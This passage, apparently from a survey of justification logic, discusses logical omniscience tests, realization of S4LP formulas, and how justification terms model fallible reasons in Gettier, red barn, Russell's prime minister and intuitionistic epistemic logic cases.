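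3. The theorems of S4 include all propositional tautologies, and its theorems without □ are exactly these. Recognizing tautologies is co-NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have such certificates.
4. Therefore NP = co-NP.

If S4 passed the strong test, the algorithm would recognize theorems without guessing, and P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, would equal NP. So □F fails the weak test if NP ≠ co-NP and the strong test if P ≠ NP, and both conjectures are widely accepted. Weaker conjectures are enough for S4 itself. Recognizing its theorems is PSPACE-complete, so passing the weak test would imply NP = PSPACE. Artemov and Kuznets use only the tautologies so that their argument covers every modal logic that is conservative over classical logic and proves □F exactly when it proves F. The argument also applies to □F in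 S4LP.

Artemov and Kuznets show that, unless NP = co-NP, S4 still fails the logical omniscience test when proofs are measured by their number of lines instead of symbols. In their argument, a machine can't simply guess the whole proof, because one line might be enormous. It instead guesses which lines are instances of which axiom schemes and which lines follow from which others, and then computes the most general formula that a proof of this shape establishes. The result also holds when necessitation is restricted to axioms, because the theorems stay the same and their proofs only get longer.

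### Why t:F passes

In a theorem of the form t:F, the term describes a proof of F. Suppose that the constant a justifies the axiom (p → p) → (q → (p → p)), that b justifies p → p, and that the constant specification has no other entries. To check the assertion (a·b):(q → (p → p)), we work out what each part of the term justifies:

- a justifies (p → p) → (q → (p → p)) and nothing else.
- b justifies p → p and nothing else.
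- a·b justifies every G such that a justifies some F → G and b justifies F. The only such formula is q → (p → p).

This confirms the assertion and gives a proof of q → (p → p) by modus ponens from two axioms. Given only □(q → (p → p)), we would have to find the axioms ourselves.

The same method works for every term. The sum s + t justifies whatever s or t justifies, and !s justifies s:F for every F that s justifies. Only the parts of the given term matter, because each operation makes a term longer. With a finite constant specification, the lists stay short. Application produces at most as many formulas as its left-hand term justifies, since each conditional F → G yields at most one G. The list for a sum is at most as long as the lists for its two terms combined, and ! keeps the length the same. The formulas grow at most quadratically with the size of the whole term, so the check takes polynomial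 time.

A finite specification does not supply a constant for every axiom, so some theorems have no justification. An infinite one solves this problem but can hide information, because a single constant may stand for infinitely many axioms. Artemov and Kuznets give two remedies. One is to write the required entries into the assertion:

c₁:A₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ:Aₙ → t:F

Any derivation uses only finitely many constants, so every theorem F has an assertion of this kind, and LP passes the strong test with it. The other remedy is to let each constant justify a whole axiom scheme, such as F → (G → F) for all F and G. If no constant justifies more than one scheme and the terms do not contain +, LP again passes the strong test. Leaving out + is harmless here because internalization never requires it.

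LP still passes the weak test if constants can justify several schemes or the terms contain +, but the lists of schemes can become very long. A conditional scheme fits almost any scheme, whereas a particular conditional fits few other formulas, so combining k schemes with l schemes can produce k·l new ones. Repeated application can make the number grow exponentially. A machine can avoid the long lists by guessing one scheme for each constant and one side of each sum.

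Nikolai Krupski began the study of theorems of the form t:F in 2006 and showed that recognizing them in LP is in NP. Samuel Buss and Kuznets later identified cases in which the problem is NP-complete. The table compares these results with those for whole logics.

| Which formulas a program has to recognize | Constants | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| all theorems of S4 | none | PSPACE-complete |
| all theorems of LP | every constant justifies every axiom | in Π₂ᵖ |
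| theorems t:F of LP | each constant justifies whole schemes | in NP |
| theorems t:F of LP | one scheme at most for each constant, and a constant for every axiom | NP-complete |
| theorems t:F of LP, with no + in t | one scheme at most for each constant | in P |
| theorems t:F of LP | a finite list | in P |
| all theorems of S4LP | any of the above | PSPACE-hard |

S4LP is PSPACE-hard because it is conservative over S4. Some irregular infinite specifications make even the theorems t:F of LP undecidable.

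The connection axiom takes us from t:F, which is often easy to check, to □F, which is as hard to check as F itself. Artemov and Kuznets recommend logics that contain both, with □F for what an agent could know in principle and t:F for what she actually knows. They cite Artemov and Nogina's combined logic as an example.

### Whether the cost has only moved into t

A sceptic may object that t:F passes the tests only because t is long. The tests compare the proof of F with the assertion, so a logic can pass by making its assertions longer. Artemov and Kuznets accept longer assertions as a natural consequence of their approach. One of their general proofs makes the objection more pressing. If a program can check knowledge assertions in polynomial time, they define a proof system in which the assertion itself counts as the proof of F, so finding a proof from the assertion takes no work.

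In 2014 Artemov and Kuznets explained why they measure the effort of proving F against the length of the knowledge assertion rather than the length of F alone. Fermat's Last Theorem is short, but stating it did not help anyone to prove it. The proof assistant Coq, by contrast, produced a term for the four colour theorem that contains enough information for another computer, though probably not a human reader, to verify the theorem. Someone who offers this term as her justification has already done the work needed to know the theorem.

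This is a good defence of t:F as a representation of explicit knowledge, but it does not cover how the agent finds t. A justification can be short and still very hard to find, like the factors of the six-hundred-digit number, and the tests apply only after somebody has found it. Artemov and Kuznets themselves note that computing a suitable knowledge assertion from F may be infeasible.

They also show how much of t a logic needs in order to pass. In one intermediate logic, □ⁿF means that n reasoning steps are enough to learn F. Its closure axiom counts the steps:

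□ⁿ(F → G) → (□ᵐF → □ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁺¹G)

The number n adds n symbols to the size of the formula, as if written in tally marks. A second logic replaces the number with an expression that records how the steps fit together. For instance, [•·•]F means that F follows from two unspecified axioms by one use of modus ponens. Replacing the dots with a different symbol for each axiom scheme gives LP without +, where each constant justifies a single scheme.

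| Assertion | Information about the proof | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| □F | none | fails | fails |
| □ⁿF | number of steps | passes if size means number of formulas | not established |
| [k]F | arrangement of the steps | passes | not established |
| t:F, without + and with one scheme per constant | arrangement of the steps, and the axioms | passes | passes |

The second row supports the sceptic, because □ⁿF gives no guidance beyond the length of the proof and still passes a version of the weak test. A padded assertion could even pass the strong test. If it contained one tally mark for every step of a brute-force search for a proof of F, an algorithm could repeat the search in time polynomial in the size of the assertion. But the assertion would usually be far longer than the proof. The advantage of a justification term is therefore how much guidance it gives for its length,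 which neither test measures.

The tests cover only theorems, so they do not apply to the traveller's knowledge that it is not snowing, which she bases on a forecast. Artemov and Kuznets leave knowledge derived from such assumptions to future work.

### Realizing formulas that already contain terms

The tests start from an assertion about one formula F, whereas realization means finding terms that make a whole law about □ explicit. Theorems of S4LP that contain no terms are theorems of S4, so Artemov's theorem already gives them a realization in LP. Fitting remarked in 2008 that all known proofs of realization for S4LP went through S4 in this way.

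Artemov and Nogina had posed a harder problem in their 2004 report. Given a theorem of S4LP that contains both □ and terms, can we replace every □ with a term, leave the existing terms alone, and obtain a theorem of LP? In simple cases we can:

| Theorem of S4LP | Realization in LP |
|---|---|
| x:p → □p | x:p → x:p |
| x:p → □x:p | x:p → !x:(x:p) |
| x:□p → □p | x:(y:p) → y:p |
| x:p → (c·!x):□p | x:p → (c·!x):(x:p) |

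In the last row, c justifies x:p → □p before the replacement and x:p → x:p after it, so the result also depends on the constant specification.

Kuznets doubted that this was the right problem. Replacing a □ in the scope of an existing term changes what that term has to justify. The formula s:□F means that s is a reason to think the agent implicitly knows F, while s:(t:F) means that s is a reason to think t justifies F for her. After a zero-knowledge protocol, the verifier has a reason of the first kind but not the second. But a realization of a mixed formula must use the same s for both.

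### Kuznets's formula

Artemov's theorem gives every theorem of S4 a normal realization, with distinct variables in place of the negative occurrences of □. Brünnler and Studer (2010), in *Proof, Computation, Complexity*, the proceedings of a workshop in Bern, included a short note in which Kuznets proved that S4LP does not always have normal realizations. His counterexample, inspired by a manuscript of Ghari's, is

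z:¬□(p ∨ q) → z:¬□(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬□p

This is a theorem of S4LP. The first half of the conclusion repeats the premise. For the second half, factivity gives ¬□(p ∨ q), and □p would imply □(p ∨ q).

The first □ is positive, because it is under a negation in the "if" part. The other two are negative. A normal realization therefore has the form

z:¬t:(p ∨ q) → z:¬x:(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬y:p

for some term t and two different variables x and y. Kuznets refutes every such formula with one-world models of LP, in which a variable is evidence only for the formulas we choose:

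- If t is not x, let p and q be false, and let z be evidence for ¬t:(p ∨ q) and nothing else. The premise is true, because p ∨ q is false and t therefore does not justify it. But z is not evidence for ¬x:(p ∨ q), so the first half of the conclusion is false.
- If t is x, let p be true, let y be evidence for p, and let z be evidence for ¬x:(p ∨ q). Let x be evidence for nothing. The premise is true, because x does not justify p ∨ q. But y:p is true, so the second half of the conclusion is false.

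The proof works for every constant specification, so adding constants would not help.

To see what goes wrong, replace z: with □ at both places. The resulting theorem of S4 has the normal realization

z:¬(x + a·y):(p ∨ q) → (d·z):¬x:(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬y:p

Here a justifies p → p ∨ q, and d justifies ¬(x + a·y):(p ∨ q) → ¬x:(p ∨ q), which follows from the sum axiom. The sum x + a·y covers both parts of the conclusion, and d·z adapts the reason z to the first part. Kuznets's formula has z in both places, so d cannot be applied to it. The two statements that z justifies must then be identical, so t has to be x, and this choice does not exclude y:p.

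If we give up normality, the same formula is easy to realize:

z:¬(a·y):(p ∨ q) → z:¬(a·y):(p ∨ q) ∧ ¬y:p

This is a theorem of LP, because y:p implies (a·y):(p ∨ q). The term a·y replaces a negative □, which a normal realization would replace with a variable. Kuznets's formula is therefore a counterexample only to normal realization. He left open whether every theorem of S4LP has a realization of some other kind.

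The problem would be too easy if the existing terms could change. We could take the forgetful projection of a theorem of S4LP and apply Artemov's theorem. This always produces a theorem of LP, but its terms may be unrelated to those in the original formula.

Artemov's algorithm needs derivations without the cut rule, so cut elimination is a natural step towards further realization theorems. Ghari proved it for most of the proof systems in his thesis. The thesis also gives realization theorems for new justification logics, by three different methods:

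- For the modal logic KB, Ghari embeds its justification counterpart in another justification logic.
- For the provability logic GL, he uses Artemov's syntactic method.
- For logics of distributed knowledge, which describe what a group could find out by pooling its members' knowledge, he uses Fitting's semantic method.

Cut elimination can't restore normal realization in S4LP. Kuznets's argument concerns the formula itself, so it holds however one derives the formula.

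### Local realizability

Two years before Kuznets's note, Fitting proved a weaker result about mixed formulas. It keeps the existing terms in place and does not require normality. A model has the local realizability property if, at each world, every true formula has a realization that is also true there. For instance, if v:□p is true at a world, then v:(t:p) must be true there for some term t.

Fitting proved that every formula unprovable in S4LP is false at some world of a model with this property. The result requires the same condition on constants as his completeness theorem for fully explanatory models. This condition still allows each axiom of LP to have its own constant.

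The proof extends the construction of fully explanatory models to boxes at any depth. Where the earlier construction adds □F → x:F, Fitting takes any formula X, replaces one □ in it with a new variable x, and adds the conditional from X to the result. For example, he adds v:□p → v:(x:p). The set stays consistent for the same reason as in the earlier construction. After doing this for every □ in every formula, he extends the set to a maximal consistent one in which every □ still has its replacement. The worlds of the model are all the maximal consistent sets with this property, and he shows there are enough of them to make □F false wherever it should be.

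This does not solve Artemov and Nogina's problem, because they asked for one choice of terms that works everywhere, and here the realization of a theorem may vary between models and between worlds. Fitting's result is therefore compatible with S4LP having a theorem that has no realization in their sense. It does lead to a second proof that LP is complete for fully explanatory models, since one can ignore the formulas with □ in a locally realizable model. Fitting obtained similar results for the combined logics based on K, T and K4. He was also puzzled that the fully explanatory condition appears in two unrelated proofs but did not yet have a use.

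### Quantifying over reasons

Local realizability involves the statement "some term justifies F", which S4LP cannot express. Fitting's quantified logic of evidence, published in the same year, adds quantifiers over justifications to LP. The implicit statement □F becomes

∃x x:F

or "there is an x that justifies F", where x does not occur in F. The laws of S4 then follow from those of LP. Closure, factivity and necessitation come directly from the application axiom, explicit factivity and internalization. Positive introspection takes one more step. Suppose that x justifies F, and let e justify x:F → ∃y y:F. Then e·!x justifies ∃y y:F, so something justifies the statement that F has a justification.

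If □F is read as ∃x x:F, the connection axiom becomes t:F → ∃x x:F, an ordinary law of quantifiers. A realization replaces ∃x x:F with s:F for a particular term s, so Artemov's theorem shows that LP has enough operations to build terms for the justifications that the laws of S4 require.

"Evidence" in this logic cannot mean proof in PA. The formula ¬∃x x:⊥ is a theorem by factivity, and internalization provides a justification for it. If justifications were proofs in PA, PA would prove its own consistency. LP avoids this because its factivity axiom applies to only one term at a time.

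The formula ¬∃x x:F means that no available justification is a reason for F. But if □F only abbreviates ∃x x:F, the traveller who has no reason to believe that it is not snowing does not know this even implicitly. To express that she has implicit knowledge without any justification, a logic needs both quantifiers and a separate □ for truth in all the situations she considers possible. The formula is then □F ∧ ¬∃x x:F. The connection axiom gives (∃x x:F) → □F, and the converse, □F → ∃x x:F, becomes a substantive claim.

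Such a logic could not keep the rule Fitting derived for S4LP: if x:F → G is a theorem and x does not occur in F or G, then □F → G is a theorem. If G is ∃y y:F, then x:F → G is a theorem, so the rule would yield □F → ∃y y:F, and everything the traveller implicitly knows would have a justification. The rule is harmless in S4LP only because S4LP has no formula that can take the place of ∃y y:F.

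## Fallible justifications and the limits of the principle, 2008 to 2026

Researchers studying realization looked for a way to get from □F to a term and assumed the step from t:F to □F. That assumption is reasonable when t is a proof, but most reasons people give for their beliefs are weaker than proofs. A witness may be guessing, and a careful person can follow good evidence to a false conclusion. Since 2008, logicians have used justification terms to describe such cases and have had to decide how much of t:F → □F to keep.

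### Good evidence for a falsehood

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but few people would say that he knows it. Artemov formalized the case in 2008 and found redundancies in it. The coins, for instance, are unnecessary, because Smith could just as well conclude that Jones or Smith will get the job.

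Gettier's second case is easier to write in symbols. Smith has seen Jones driving a Ford and believes that Jones owns one (p). He infers p ∨ q, where q means that Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has only borrowed the car, but Brown is in Barcelona. Let x be Smith's evidence about the car, so that x:p. If c justifies p → p ∨ q, then c·x justifies p ∨ q, which is true because q is true.

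S4LP cannot describe this case, because x:p implies p by factivity, and p is false. *A Logic of Interactive Proofs (Formal Theory of Knowledge Transfer)* (2012) formally derives the same conflict for the first case, showing that Gettier's assumptions contradict one another if Smith's "strong evidence" is a proof. Gettier did not mean proof, so the logic has to change.

Together, t:F → □F and □F → F imply t:F → F, so a logic that gives up t:F → F must also give up at least one of them. Suppose x:p holds but p is false. If the logic keeps t:F → □F, then □p holds too, so □ can express at most belief, as in the combined logic KJ. If □ still expresses knowledge, then x:p → □p is false, and t:F → □F needs a restriction.

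An obvious restriction would be to apply the principle only to true statements:

F ∧ t:F → □F

Smith's conclusion also shows that justified true belief does not guarantee implicit knowledge. He cannot rule out a situation in which Jones owns no Ford and Brown is in Boston. The statement p ∨ q is false in that situation, so □(p ∨ q) is false, even though p ∨ q is actually true and c·x justifies it.

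### The red barn

An example that goes back to Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke tests closure under implication. A driver passes through a district that, unknown to her, has many papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. She happens to look at a real one and believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that she knows this, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. Now suppose that the barn is red and none of the fakes are. If she notices the colour, she seems to know that it is a red barn. But anyone who knows that it is a red barn ought to know that it is a barn.

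In epistemic logic the two verdicts are □(barn ∧ red) and ¬□barn, which contradict each other by closure. In his 2008 treatment, Artemov gave each belief its own reason. Let u be the sight of the barn's shape, v the sight of its shape and colour, and a the justification of an axiom:

- u:barn
- v:(barn ∧ red)
- a:(barn ∧ red → barn)
- (a·v):barn, by application

He noted, outside the formal language, that v and a give her knowledge but u does not. There is no conflict, because closure provides a·v, not u, as the reason for "barn". She knows that it is a barn because she has recognized a red barn.

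If terms stand only for reasons good enough for knowledge, S4LP can describe the driver as well. Then u:barn is false, (a·v):barn is true, and the connection axiom yields □barn. This is correct, since she has ruled out every situation without a red barn.

The principle is harder to accept for an ordinary driver in an ordinary district. We would normally say that she can tell there is a barn by seeing it. But if u:barn is true in S4LP, then so are □barn and □u:barn. She must therefore have ruled out every situation in which the object is a fake and every situation in which u is a bad reason, which few drivers have done. If we use S4LP to describe her, we must either deny that she has a justification or credit her with knowledge about the district that she has never acquired.

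### Justification without belief

Both examples still allow the principle to hold for belief. It cannot fail in a Fitting model, because the truth clause for t:F includes □F. In 2012 Artemov introduced models for J that separate the justification from the belief, and Kuznets and Thomas Studer extended them to other justification logics that year. These "modular models" are possible-worlds models in which every term denotes a set of formulas at each world. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov 2018) explains that t:F is true at a world exactly when F belongs to the set that t denotes there.

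The sets must respect the operations on terms, as evidence functions do. Artemov presents such sets as an answer to the question of what kind of object a justification is, comparable to treating a predicate as the set of things it applies to.

Artemov connects t:F with □F through a separate condition, "justification yields belief": if t:F is true at a world, then F is true at every world accessible from it. This is the connection axiom with □ read as belief. Modular models that satisfy the condition amount to Fitting models, and those that violate it contain a world where some t:F is true but □F is false.

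A juror might be in such a position if she sees that a fingerprint is evidence of the defendant's guilt but has doubts and does not believe that he is guilty. In a Fitting model, her lack of belief makes t:F false. In a modular model without the condition, t:F depends only on what the fingerprint supports, and her doubts affect only □F.

The laws of terms alone do not determine which description is better. J is complete both for Fitting models and for models with a single world and no accessibility relation, so someone who reasons only with terms cannot tell whether justification yields belief.

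### Russell's prime minister

Artemov concedes that two modal operators, one for justified belief and one for knowledge, would be enough for the Gettier and red barn examples. He thinks they are not enough when somebody has a bad reason for a statement and there is also a good one. His main example comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man believes the late Prime Minister's last name began with a B. This is true, since the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman. But the man believes it because he thinks it was Balfour, so he does not know it.

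Let B be the statement about the initial, w the wrong reason and r the right one. With two modal operators we can write that B is true, that the man justifiably believes B, and that he does not know B. The same three formulas would also describe a case in which no right reason was available, because they have no term for r.

Artemov gives a mathematical counterpart, in which someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is correct, and dividing both numbers by 16 is a correct way to reach it. Crossing out digits fails for 12/24, where removing the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

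To model Russell's case, Artemov adds two sets of terms to a one-world model in which each term denotes a set of formulas. One set contains the justifications that the agent accepts, and the other contains the justifications that produce knowledge. Both include all constants and are closed under application. Knowledge-producing terms may justify only truths. Belief and knowledge then have definitions:

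- The agent believes F if some accepted term justifies F.
- The agent knows F if some term that is both accepted and knowledge-producing justifies F.

Artemov calls the result a justification epistemic model. For Russell's case he chooses the following one:

- B is true, and w and r each justify B and nothing else.
- Every axiom has its own constant, which justifies only that axiom.
- The term s·t justifies exactly what one use of modus ponens yields from s and t.
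- The accepted terms are the constants, w, and whatever application builds from them.
- The knowledge-producing terms are the constants, r, and whatever application builds from them.

In this model B is true, w justifies it, and the man believes it because he accepts w. The proof that he does not know B takes four steps:

1. A term that is both accepted and knowledge-producing contains neither w nor r, so it consists of constants alone.
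2. Make B false and leave the rest of the model as it is. Every term still justifies the same formulas, because these depend only on what the constants, w and r justify.
3. The constants justify axioms, which remain true in the changed model, and modus ponens preserves truth. So everything that a term built from constants justifies is true there.
4. B is false in the changed model, so no term built from constants justifies B.

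Factivity does not distinguish the two reasons, because w justifies only B, and B is true. In this model t:F → F holds for every term, including w. A logic could therefore adopt factivity as an axiom and still count the man's bad reason as a justification.

Modal operators cannot express the difference either. Suppose one operator means "some accepted term justifies F" and another means "some knowledge-producing term justifies F". Both hold for B, the first because of w and the second because of r. Knowledge requires a single term that is both accepted and knowledge-producing, and the conjunction of the two operators does not guarantee that such a term exists.

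The connection axiom fails for some terms when the original model and the changed one are treated as two possible worlds. By step 3, everything the man knows in the original world is also true in the changed one, so his knowledge does not rule out the changed world. B is false there, so □B is false in the original world. Both w:B → □B and r:B → □B fail, the first because w is a bad reason and the second because the man ignores r. The axiom holds only for terms that he accepts and that produce knowledge.

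Artemov defines accessibility differently because he wants to determine when models with justifications reduce to ordinary possible-worlds models. He counts a world as accessible if everything that any term justifies is true there. This makes t:F → □F valid for every term. But r then rules out the changed world even though the man ignores r, so □B is true and no longer expresses what he knows. The reduction also requires that the model be fully explanatory and that all terms justify the same formulas, which erases the difference between w and r.

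In these models, the modeller decides which justifications produce knowledge, and the models do not explain why those do and others do not. The definition leaves much of this choice open. For instance, it requires the knowledge-producing terms to be closed under application, but it does not require the parts of such a term to produce knowledge. In Gettier's second case, c·x justifies only the true statement p ∨ q, so a modeller could list c·x as knowledge-producing and leave out x. Smith would then know p ∨ q.

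### Accepted, conclusive and adequate reasons

In 2014 Alexandru Baltag, Bryan Renne and Sonja Smets published a logic that also distinguishes between having evidence, accepting it and the evidence being conclusive. They combined justification terms with ideas from the theory of belief revision, which studies how people should change their minds. In these models, the agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. □F is stronger than belief, since it requires F to be true in every world at least as plausible as the actual one. It expresses a kind of knowledge that no further true information would overturn.

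Gettier's second case fits such a ranking. Smith finds the worlds where Jones owns a Ford most plausible, so he believes p ∨ q. Jones owns no Ford in the actual world, where Brown is in Barcelona, or in a second world, where Brown is in Boston. Suppose Smith finds these two worlds equally plausible. Then □(p ∨ q) is false, because p ∨ q is false in the second world. Smith accepts his evidence, but it is not conclusive. In this logic, accepted evidence leads to belief, but only conclusive evidence leads from explicit to implicit knowledge.

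Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, use a simpler language. They add a belief operator and, for each reason t, a formula which states that t is adequate. If we write Bel for belief and Ad(t) for adequacy, their two central axioms are

- t:F → (Ad(t) → F)
- t:F → (Bel Ad(t) → Bel F)

The first means that an adequate reason supports only truths. The second means that an agent who believes a reason is adequate also believes what it supports. Having a reason for F therefore does not by itself imply that F is true or that the agent believes F. The truth of F follows if the reason is also adequate, and belief in F follows if the agent believes the reason is adequate. Either condition can hold without the other.

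The two conditions lead to two notions of justified true belief. On the internal notion, the agent has a reason for F that she believes to be adequate, and F is true. On the external notion, the reason must really be adequate, and the truth of F follows. Smith's belief in p ∨ q satisfies the internal notion only, because his reason also supports the false statement p. Egré and colleagues conclude that Gettier refuted the internal notion and left the external one standing. They propose to define knowledge as external justified true belief:

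KF ↔ there is a t such that t:F ∧ Bel Ad(t) ∧ Ad(t)

So t:F implies KF if the agent rightly believes that t is adequate. Artemov's models have the same restriction, with "knowledge-producing" in place of "adequate".

However, adequacy applies to everything that a reason supports. Egré and colleagues have no operation for combining reasons, and a reason that supports F also supports every logical consequence of F. The evidence about the car itself supports p ∨ q, and the same evidence supports the false statement p, so one cannot approve c·x while rejecting x. The drawback is that a reason no longer records how many steps of inference the agent needs.

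A reason can also support nothing false and still be inadequate. This is how Egré and colleagues explain the barns:

| Reason | Supports only truths | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Jones drives a Ford, so he owns one | no | no |
| It looks like a barn, in a district with fakes | yes, by luck | no |
| It looks like a barn, in an ordinary district | yes | yes |

In the district with fakes, the same appearance would have misled the driver if she had looked at a different building. This explanation depends on what could easily have happened, but the formal models place no conditions on nearby situations. In these models, a reason is adequate at a world if it leaves that world open. Egré and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy undefined, and they admit that a definition might presuppose knowledge.

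Egré and colleagues allow an agent to know F on the basis of an adequate reason without knowing that the reason is adequate. To know that as well, she would need another adequate reason, or the same one if it supports its own adequacy. In S4LP, by contrast, t:F → □t:F is a theorem. Their account therefore easily handles the driver in the ordinary district. Her reason is adequate, so she knows that there is a barn, even if she has not investigated the district.

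The definition of K contains an existential quantifier, which raises a problem about mixed reasons. Suppose someone with excellent eyesight sees that a distant figure is either Tweedledee or Tweedledum. A friend has told her that Tweedledum is abroad, so she also believes the figure is Tweedledee, but it is in fact Tweedledum. Her eyesight gives her an adequate reason for the disjunction, and the friend's report gives her an inadequate one. Does she know that the figure is one of the two?

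Egré and colleagues are inclined to think so. If she discovered that the friend was wrong, she could still rely on her eyesight. By the same standard, Russell's man would know B if he accepted r in addition to w, and Artemov's definition gives the same result. A stricter definition would require all her reasons for the belief to be adequate. Egré and colleagues regard this as a more robust kind of knowledge, but they don't require it for knowledge in general.

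Egré and colleagues also describe a difficult case for their view. A university department has twenty members. Someone has read in an official document that one of them is a logician, which is an adequate reason to believe it. She also believes that each of the first nineteen people on the list is a logician, because she misunderstands what their specialities involve. It is awkward to say that she knows the department has a logician when nearly all her reasons for thinking so are bad. Egré and colleagues accept that she does know, on the assumption that she values all her reasons equally, and they grant that intuitions may differ.

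They suggest that what makes a statement true might explain adequacy. Alessandro Giordani has developed a logic along these lines, with terms for justifiers, which are grounds for taking a statement to be true, and for truthmakers, which are grounds for its being true. In Gettier's second case, Smith's justifier for p ∨ q concerns Jones's car, while the truthmaker is Brown's presence in Barcelona. Giordani also distinguishes implicit justifiers, which are available to support a statement, from explicit ones, which the agent uses. For Russell's man, r is an implicit justifier of B and w is an explicit one.

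### What the agent would have believed

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge depends on what a person would believe if things were different. Ghari (2025), in *Justification logics with counterfactual and relevant conditionals*, expresses this by adding a conditional F > G, "if F were true, G would be true", to justification logic. He reads t:F as "the agent believes F for the reason t", without factivity. Knowledge of F by the method t then has four parts:

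F ∧ t:F ∧ (¬F > ¬t:F) ∧ (F > t:F)

The third part, sensitivity, means that if F were false, the agent would not believe it by this method. The fourth, adherence, means that if F were true, she would.

Smith's belief in p ∨ q is not sensitive. If Brown were in Boston, p ∨ q would be false, but Smith would still believe it because of his evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Ghari's model of the case has two worlds, one for each city, and Jones owns no Ford in either. Every term in the model justifies every formula, so Smith also has a justification for contradictions. The model is enough to show that certain formulas are not derivable, but it represents Smith poorly. If we add a third world where Jones does own a Ford and let Smith's reasons support exactly what is true there, his beliefs are consistent and his belief in p ∨ q is still not sensitive.

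Sensitivity also gives a plausible result for the red barn if we keep track of the method. If there were no barn in front of the driver, there might well be a fake of another colour, and she would still believe from its shape that it was a barn, so her belief by the method u is not sensitive. But she would not see a red barn, so she would not believe "barn" by the method a·v. Nozick's conditions therefore allow her to know that it is a barn by a·v but not by u, which agrees with Artemov's treatment.

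Ghari combines this logic with an S5 operator □ and adds no connection axiom. In his models □F means that F is true at every world where the ordinary laws of logic hold, which he describes as infallible knowledge. He proves three independence results:

- Justified true belief in F does not imply □F.
- Nozick's four conditions together do not imply □F.
- □F does not imply Nozick's conditions, since the agent may not believe F by the method t.

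For the second result, Ghari uses an example by Colin McGinn. You visit a country whose inhabitants have a custom of pretending to be in pain, and you believe all of them. One man, N, really is in constant pain and does not pretend. If N were not in pain, he would not act as if he were, so you would not believe he was. Your belief about N satisfies Nozick's conditions, but McGinn denies that it is knowledge, because among so many pretenders you are right about N only by accident. In Ghari's model, □ also fails for this belief, because there is a world where N is not in pain.

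The failure of □ shows that adding Nozick's conditions to the "if" part of t:F → □F cannot recover the principle for infallible knowledge. It does little to support McGinn's verdict, because with this definition of □ nobody knows any statement that is false at even one ordinary world in the model, however well she tracks the truth. The doctor who treats N for his illness would fail the same test in that model.

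Ghari reaches the same conclusion in a second logic, whose conditional is valid only if its two parts share an atomic statement. His example is Roderick Chisholm's sheep. You see what appears to be a sheep in a field, so you believe there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog in disguise, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind a hill. Ghari's model makes your belief sensitive by stipulating that if there had been no sheep in the field, you would not have believed there was one. This doesn't fit the story well, because if the hidden sheep had wandered off, you would still have seen the disguised dog and believed the same thing. Your belief therefore fails the sensitivity condition, and Nozick's account seems to give the right answer in Chisholm's case after all.

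### Knowledge weaker than truth

In all these cases the justifications are fallible and knowledge is factive. Intuitionistic epistemic logic reverses this. Artemov and Tudor Protopopescu introduced it in 2016, under the name IEL, for an agent who follows the BHK interpretation. To assert A is to have a proof of A, and KA means that there is conclusive verification that A has a proof. Anyone who has a proof can check it, so the logic has the axiom

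A → KA

The converse, KA → A, is not valid, because a zero-knowledge protocol or the word of a reliable authority can verify that a proof exists without providing it. The logic has the weaker axiom KA → ¬¬A, so an agent cannot know something that has been refuted.

Su (2026), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic IEL with Justification*, adds the terms and axioms of LP to this logic. Su treats only factive justifications, because an intuitionistic justification is naturally a proof. The connection axiom then needs no separate defence:

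1. t:A → A, by factivity for terms.
2. A → KA, by the axiom of IEL.
3. t:A → KA, from lines 1 and 2.

Su nevertheless lists it among the axioms for convenience. The full order of strength is

t:A → A → KA → ¬¬A

where each arrow links one formula to the next. In S4LP, truth is the weakest of the three notions t:F, □F and F. Here it lies between explicit justification and knowledge.

The extra axiom of S4LPN, ¬t:A → K¬t:A, is also redundant, since it is an instance of A → KA. In the classical setting, it required the traveller to recognize bad testimony. It is harmless in the intuitionistic setting because asserting ¬t:A requires a proof that t:A leads to a contradiction, and whoever has that proof can verify it.

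Reasons for knowledge claims are also simpler in Su's logic than in S4LP, because a proof of A is enough to get KA. If a justifies A → KA, then application gives t:A → (a·t):KA. The corresponding term in S4LP, c·!t, contains the proof checker !, because there the agent gets from A to □A only through her reason for A.

The models have two relations. The first orders the states of an idealized mathematician, who keeps the proofs she has and finds new ones over time. The second leads from a state to later states at which everything verified so far has a proof. The formula t:A requires A to be true at the current state and all later ones, while KA requires this only at the states the second relation reaches. The first relation also reaches all of those states, so the connection axiom is valid for the same reason as in the earlier models with a stricter relation for explicit knowledge.

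Su uses a two-state model to prove that Kp → t:p is not a theorem. The mathematician has no proof of p at state 1 but has one at state 2. The second relation leads from both states only to state 2, so Kp is true at state 1. The term t counts as evidence for p at both states, unlike in the traveller's case, where the implicit knowledge lacked a reason. But t:p is false at state 1 because p is not yet true there.

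The derivation of t:A → KA depends on intuitionistic logic. With the law of excluded middle, ¬¬A would imply A, so the chain A → KA → ¬¬A would make KA equivalent to A. The agent would then know every truth, and t:A → KA would be equivalent to factivity, t:A → A.
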